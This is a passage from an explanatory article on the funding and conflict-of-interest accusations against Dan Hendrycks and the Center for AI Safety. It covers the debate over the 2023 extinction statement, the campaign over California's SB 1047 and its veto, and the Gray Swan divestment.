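Most of Hendrycks's public replies addressed the charges that extinction was a fringe concern and a distraction. He told the Times that people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many in the field privately had the same fears. In an email to the Australian broadcaster ABC, quoted in its *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, he wrote that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

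Hendrycks told Popular Science that it would be reckless to prioritise present harms exclusively and also reckless to ignore them. In the press release, he mentioned malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks that governments and companies had to deal with while preparing for more dangerous systems.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Hendrycks doesn't care about present harms. It is a weaker answer to Cho, who said that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room", and to Venkatasubramanian's later point that Congress might give AI only one serious look. Someone can care about both kinds of harm and still draw attention away from one of them. Hendrycks offered no evidence in these replies about whether that had happened, and neither did Cho or Venkatasubramanian in their interviews.

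Hendrycks took a $1 salary and no equity at xAI to avoid conflicts of interest, according to TIME. CAIS's newsletter had warned that a new AI company under Musk would increase competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask about the company's approach, and the conversation led to the job. He stood by the warning after joining, but said he would rather help make xAI's systems as safe as possible.

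The terms are a strong argument against the claim that he was promoting fear of AI to profit from xAI. They don't rule out other interests, such as access to Musk and influence over a major company. They also have no bearing on Open Philanthropy, whose grants went to CAIS.

Of the three funding arguments, Hendrycks answered the first most directly, by distinguishing AI safety from effective altruism and pointing to the many researchers who were privately worried. He did not address the second, and in the 2023 coverage he did not say what would have happened if CAIS and Open Philanthropy had disagreed. He partly answered the third by telling reporters who funded CAIS, though he doesn't seem to have explained why the announcement left this out.

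## How was the funding used against SB 1047, and how did Hendrycks respond?

Opponents of SB 1047 brought up CAIS's donors more often than critics of the 2023 statement had. Most who did were commentators. Marc Andreessen's venture firm did not mention the donors in its formal letter against the bill, nor did Governor Gavin Newsom when he vetoed it. Hendrycks gave up his stake in a company that critics expected to profit from the bill, but he said little about who had funded CAIS.

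### The bill and its sponsors

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities, take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut them down. Catastrophic harm meant at least $500 million in damage or a mass-casualty event. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any model known at the time, according to *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024). State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, the legislature approved the final version in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

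The CAIS Action Fund was one of three outside groups that sponsored the bill, which means they helped shape and promote it. The others were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California, a progressive nonprofit. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast quoted by the online publication Pirate Wires that the fund gave technical advice but that Wiener and his staff "made the final call".

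Critics said that CAIS had effectively written the bill. CAIS did have a large part in the drafting and supplied much of the expertise, but it did not control the result. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, traces one major provision, a public computing cluster for academics, to Economic Security. KQED reported that Wiener also amended the bill in August after advice from companies including Anthropic.

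### "EA just doing EA things"

The earliest attacks on SB 1047 focused on beliefs and did not mention funding. In April 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball argued that the bill served "a small group of people" who thought the spread of AI threatened humanity's existence. Marginal Revolution published his argument as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024).

Over the summer, opponents of SB 1047 brought CAIS's donors into the debate. Brian Chau, of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, called CAIS an "SBF-funded doomersayer non-profit" in the newsletter From the New World, referring to Sam Bankman-Fried. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that in July Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" when shown a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, some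 of them funded by Jaan Tallinn. In August Chau wrote in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that "Doomer billionaires" were paying the salaries at CAIS.

Ball gave the fullest version that month in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He argued that after ChatGPT's release, lawmakers wanted to regulate AI and turned to the only groups that had shown up, which were led by "doomers" and mostly funded by effective altruists. In Washington, lawmakers then heard other opinions at Senate forums with more than 150 participants. Sacramento had no such process, so in his account Wiener heard mainly from one side.

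This account of how a small movement could gain influence is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. Astral Codex Ten supports part of it. Its author's former girlfriend once explained AI risk to Wiener, who reportedly took her words to heart. But that example involves persuasion rather than a grant.

Ball's evidence about money is weaker. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more housing, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Wiener already championed that cause, and Ball gave no evidence that the grants affected Wiener's views on AI.

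Ball also wrote that almost every relevant party outside effective altruism opposed the bill. But Economic Security was a sponsor, and Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA came to support it. Astral Codex Ten reported that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll jointly worded by its supporters and opponents.

Others named different powerful interests behind the bill. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) described its backers as people connected to Musk, whose company Hendrycks advised. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, called it "blatant regulatory capture" that would favour large technology companies, although Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. A bill can serve several interests at once, but these accounts differ so much that a reader would learn little about SB 1047's provisions from any of them.

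Ball was much friendlier after the veto. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he called the AI safety movement "a long-term friend" of people who want technology to improve the world, and suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces that both sides might accept.

### Objections to the text

Most of the formal case against SB 1047 did not depend on who funded CAIS. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the firm known as a16z, sent Wiener a 14-page letter on 2 August that mentions neither CAIS nor effective altruism. The firm argued that terms such as "reasonable assurance" were too vague, that developers could face perjury charges over uncertain predictions, and that the rules would hurt open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. It also argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden trade between states.

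Midha, a partner at the firm, argued that the bill would soon reach startups because its computing threshold was fixed while computing was becoming cheaper. But under the amended bill, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and cheaper computing would bring some models below that amount. The firm's letter made a better objection, that people who modified a covered model might have duties under the bill even if their own work cost little.

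Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, complained that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". Her objection is close to the "doomer" charge, but it concerns the bill's priorities and could be right whoever funded CAIS. Lovely replied that Wiener and the leaders of the other two sponsors cared more about catastrophes well short of extinction. None of those three worked at CAIS, so his reply doesn't settle what CAIS wanted. Hendrycks has put the probability of doom from AI at 80%, according to the journalist Tim Lee, whom Chau quoted in From the New World.

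Chau argued that CAIS had designed the bill to harm AI research because it thinks the research is likely to cause extinction. That belief is a good reason to look for provisions that would slow research unnecessarily, but it doesn't show that the bill contained any.

The objections to the bill's text also led to amendments, which the remarks about donors could not have done. The August amendments removed some criminal penalties and stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. They also dropped a planned oversight division. Chau complained that the division had only changed its name, and the final bill still created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development.

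Newsom's stated reasons also concerned the bill's text. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a system was used in risky settings. The message does not mention CAIS, its donors or effective altruism. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

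Newsom's veto message doesn't show what persuaded him in private. Astral Codex Ten argued that his stated reasons were insincere and suggested that wealthy technology investors had influenced him, particularly Ron Conway, one of his major donors. This suggestion also infers motive from money, so it needs the same caution as the charges against CAIS.

### Who was paying CAIS during the campaign?

The dates both help and hurt the critics.

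| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | CAIS creates the Action Fund, partly because Wiener and other policymakers had been in touch |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy makes its exit grant, meant to cover about a year of operations |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes the bill |
| About October 2024 | The year covered by the exit grant ends |

Wiener first contacted CAIS while Open Philanthropy was still its main funder, and the exit grant was meant to last throughout the bill's life. Chau's remark about salaries was therefore probably partly true, although most of CAIS's budget came from elsewhere by then.

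Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding CAIS about four months before SB 1047 appeared. Because it had said there would be no next grant, CAIS had little reason to support the bill in order to win one. The Action Fund's main known donor was Tallinn, not Open Philanthropy. General support for a charity can still help its lobbying arm indirectly, for instance by paying for research that the lobbyists use.

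Tan's joke therefore described the lobbying's funding more accurately than the articles about Open Philanthropy did. Pirate Wires put Open Philanthropy's grants at around $10 million and Ball put them at nearly $10 million, but the published total was $12.5 million. Neither Pirate Wires nor Ball mentioned that the grants had ended. The label "SBF-funded" was accurate for 2022, but FTX collapsed 15 months before Wiener introduced the bill, leaving Bankman-Fried with no more money to give.

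### The Gray Swan charge

A second accusation was that Hendrycks would make money from the law. On 19 July 2024 Brandon Gorrell reported in Pirate Wires (2024) that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that sold AI safety tools and had launched publicly three days earlier. SB 1047 required outside audits of large models, and Gorrell argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market his organisation had helped to create and that Gray Swan might set the standards for judging whether a model was safe.

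Hendrycks answered that the audits would resemble those of an accounting firm, which checks whether a company did what it said it did. He said Gray Swan had no plan to offer them and that he was only an adviser. Gorrell replied that a developer would still need testing tools to produce the evidence for an auditor, and that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

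Gorrell made the stronger argument. A company can benefit from an audit requirement without being the auditor, just as a maker of accounting software can benefit from tax law. Disclosure was also a problem, because Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July, two weeks before the company's public launch, and people who heard him had no easy way to learn of his stake. But Gorrell showed only that Hendrycks could profit, not that the prospect had influenced the bill or his support for it.

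Six days after the report, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks had decided to divest his "entire financial stake" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company said it took no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. Fortune (2024) reported that Hendrycks had announced the decision on X.

Neither Pirate Wires nor Gray Swan gave the size of Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan. Astral Codex Ten first credited him with giving away about $20 million in equity, then corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity that Hendrycks says he turned down at xAI.

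Hendrycks also challenged investors who opposed the bill to give up their own stakes. The challenge exposed a double standard, since Andreessen Horowitz managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies and had at least as clear a financial interest in the outcome as he did. But it was unrealistic, because Hendrycks could give up one holding and keep his main job, whereas investing is a venture firm's whole business. The firm had also disclosed its investments in its letter to Wiener.

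Divesting is a good answer to the charge about money, because without equity or pay Hendrycks would gain nothing directly if the bill increased Gray Swan's sales. But he might still gain influence or reputation, and he gave up the stake only after a reporter had drawn attention to it.

Giving up his shares does not answer the charge about ideology. It suggests that Hendrycks was, in Andreessen's terms, a "Baptist" and not a "Bootlegger", but Ball and Chau already thought he was a believer. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone would gladly give up shares to pass a law meant to prevent that. To answer Ball and Chau, Hendrycks needed to show that the bill made sense to people who don't share his fears.

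### His argument in TIME

Hendrycks published *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People* in TIME in late August, the week of the Assembly vote. He argued that safety rules would protect the AI industry from its own disasters. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Regulators responded with stricter rules, nuclear plants became more expensive to build and run, and the industry stopped expanding for 30 years. He argued that a major AI accident could do the same to AI, and that modest rules adopted early would make one less likely.

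The argument works even for a reader who thinks extinction is very unlikely, because an accident could ruin an industry without threatening humanity. The example is its weak point, because Hendrycks conceded that stricter rules might not have prevented the meltdown, and by his own account regulation made nuclear power expensive. An opponent could conclude that heavy regulation is the danger. Hendrycks would need to show that rules written before a disaster are lighter than rules written after one, which is plausible, but he did not show it.

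He also argued that if the risks were imaginary, developers had no reason to fear liability. But a company has to pay for the tests, audits and lawyers needed to comply, whether or not its model ever causes a catastrophe.

The essay does not mention Open Philanthropy or effective altruism. Its closest remark is that the bill was not drafted by Big Tech or by "those focused on distant future scenarios". The remark fits his rejection of strong longtermism, and he cited a warning from Anthropic that serious risks could emerge in one to three years. But it doesn't rebut the label "doomer", since a doomer can expect a catastrophe soon rather than in the distant future.

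Hendrycks had questioned his opponents' motives as well. Goldman reported that Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". Andreessen Horowitz discussed the bill's content at length in its letter, and some of its objections deserved an answer even if the firm would have opposed any bill.

### The accusations in 2025 and the language of national security

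In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also separately alleged that some AI safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that safety groups saw the remarks as an attempt to intimidate the industry's critics. Zeff's summary of the allegations does not name CAIS, so it is unclear whether either man was referring to it.

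Chau had made a different accusation during the fight over SB 1047. He wrote in From the New World that effective altruists were reframing their case for slowing AI as one about terrorism and national security. As evidence, he quoted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. It said that many people at certain other organisations shared its views but gave "the watered-down version" in public. The quotation does not identify those organisations.

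In July 2026 the website of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund described it as a nonpartisan group that promotes policies to "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against threats to national security. Its listed priorities included American chip manufacturing, the security of computing power and the prevention of malicious use. The page did not mention extinction, although its appeal for donations referred to "global-scale risk", and it did not explain the emphasis on national security. Hendrycks had already told Bloomberg in 2024 that SB 1047 was focused on national security, particularly the protection of critical infrastructure.
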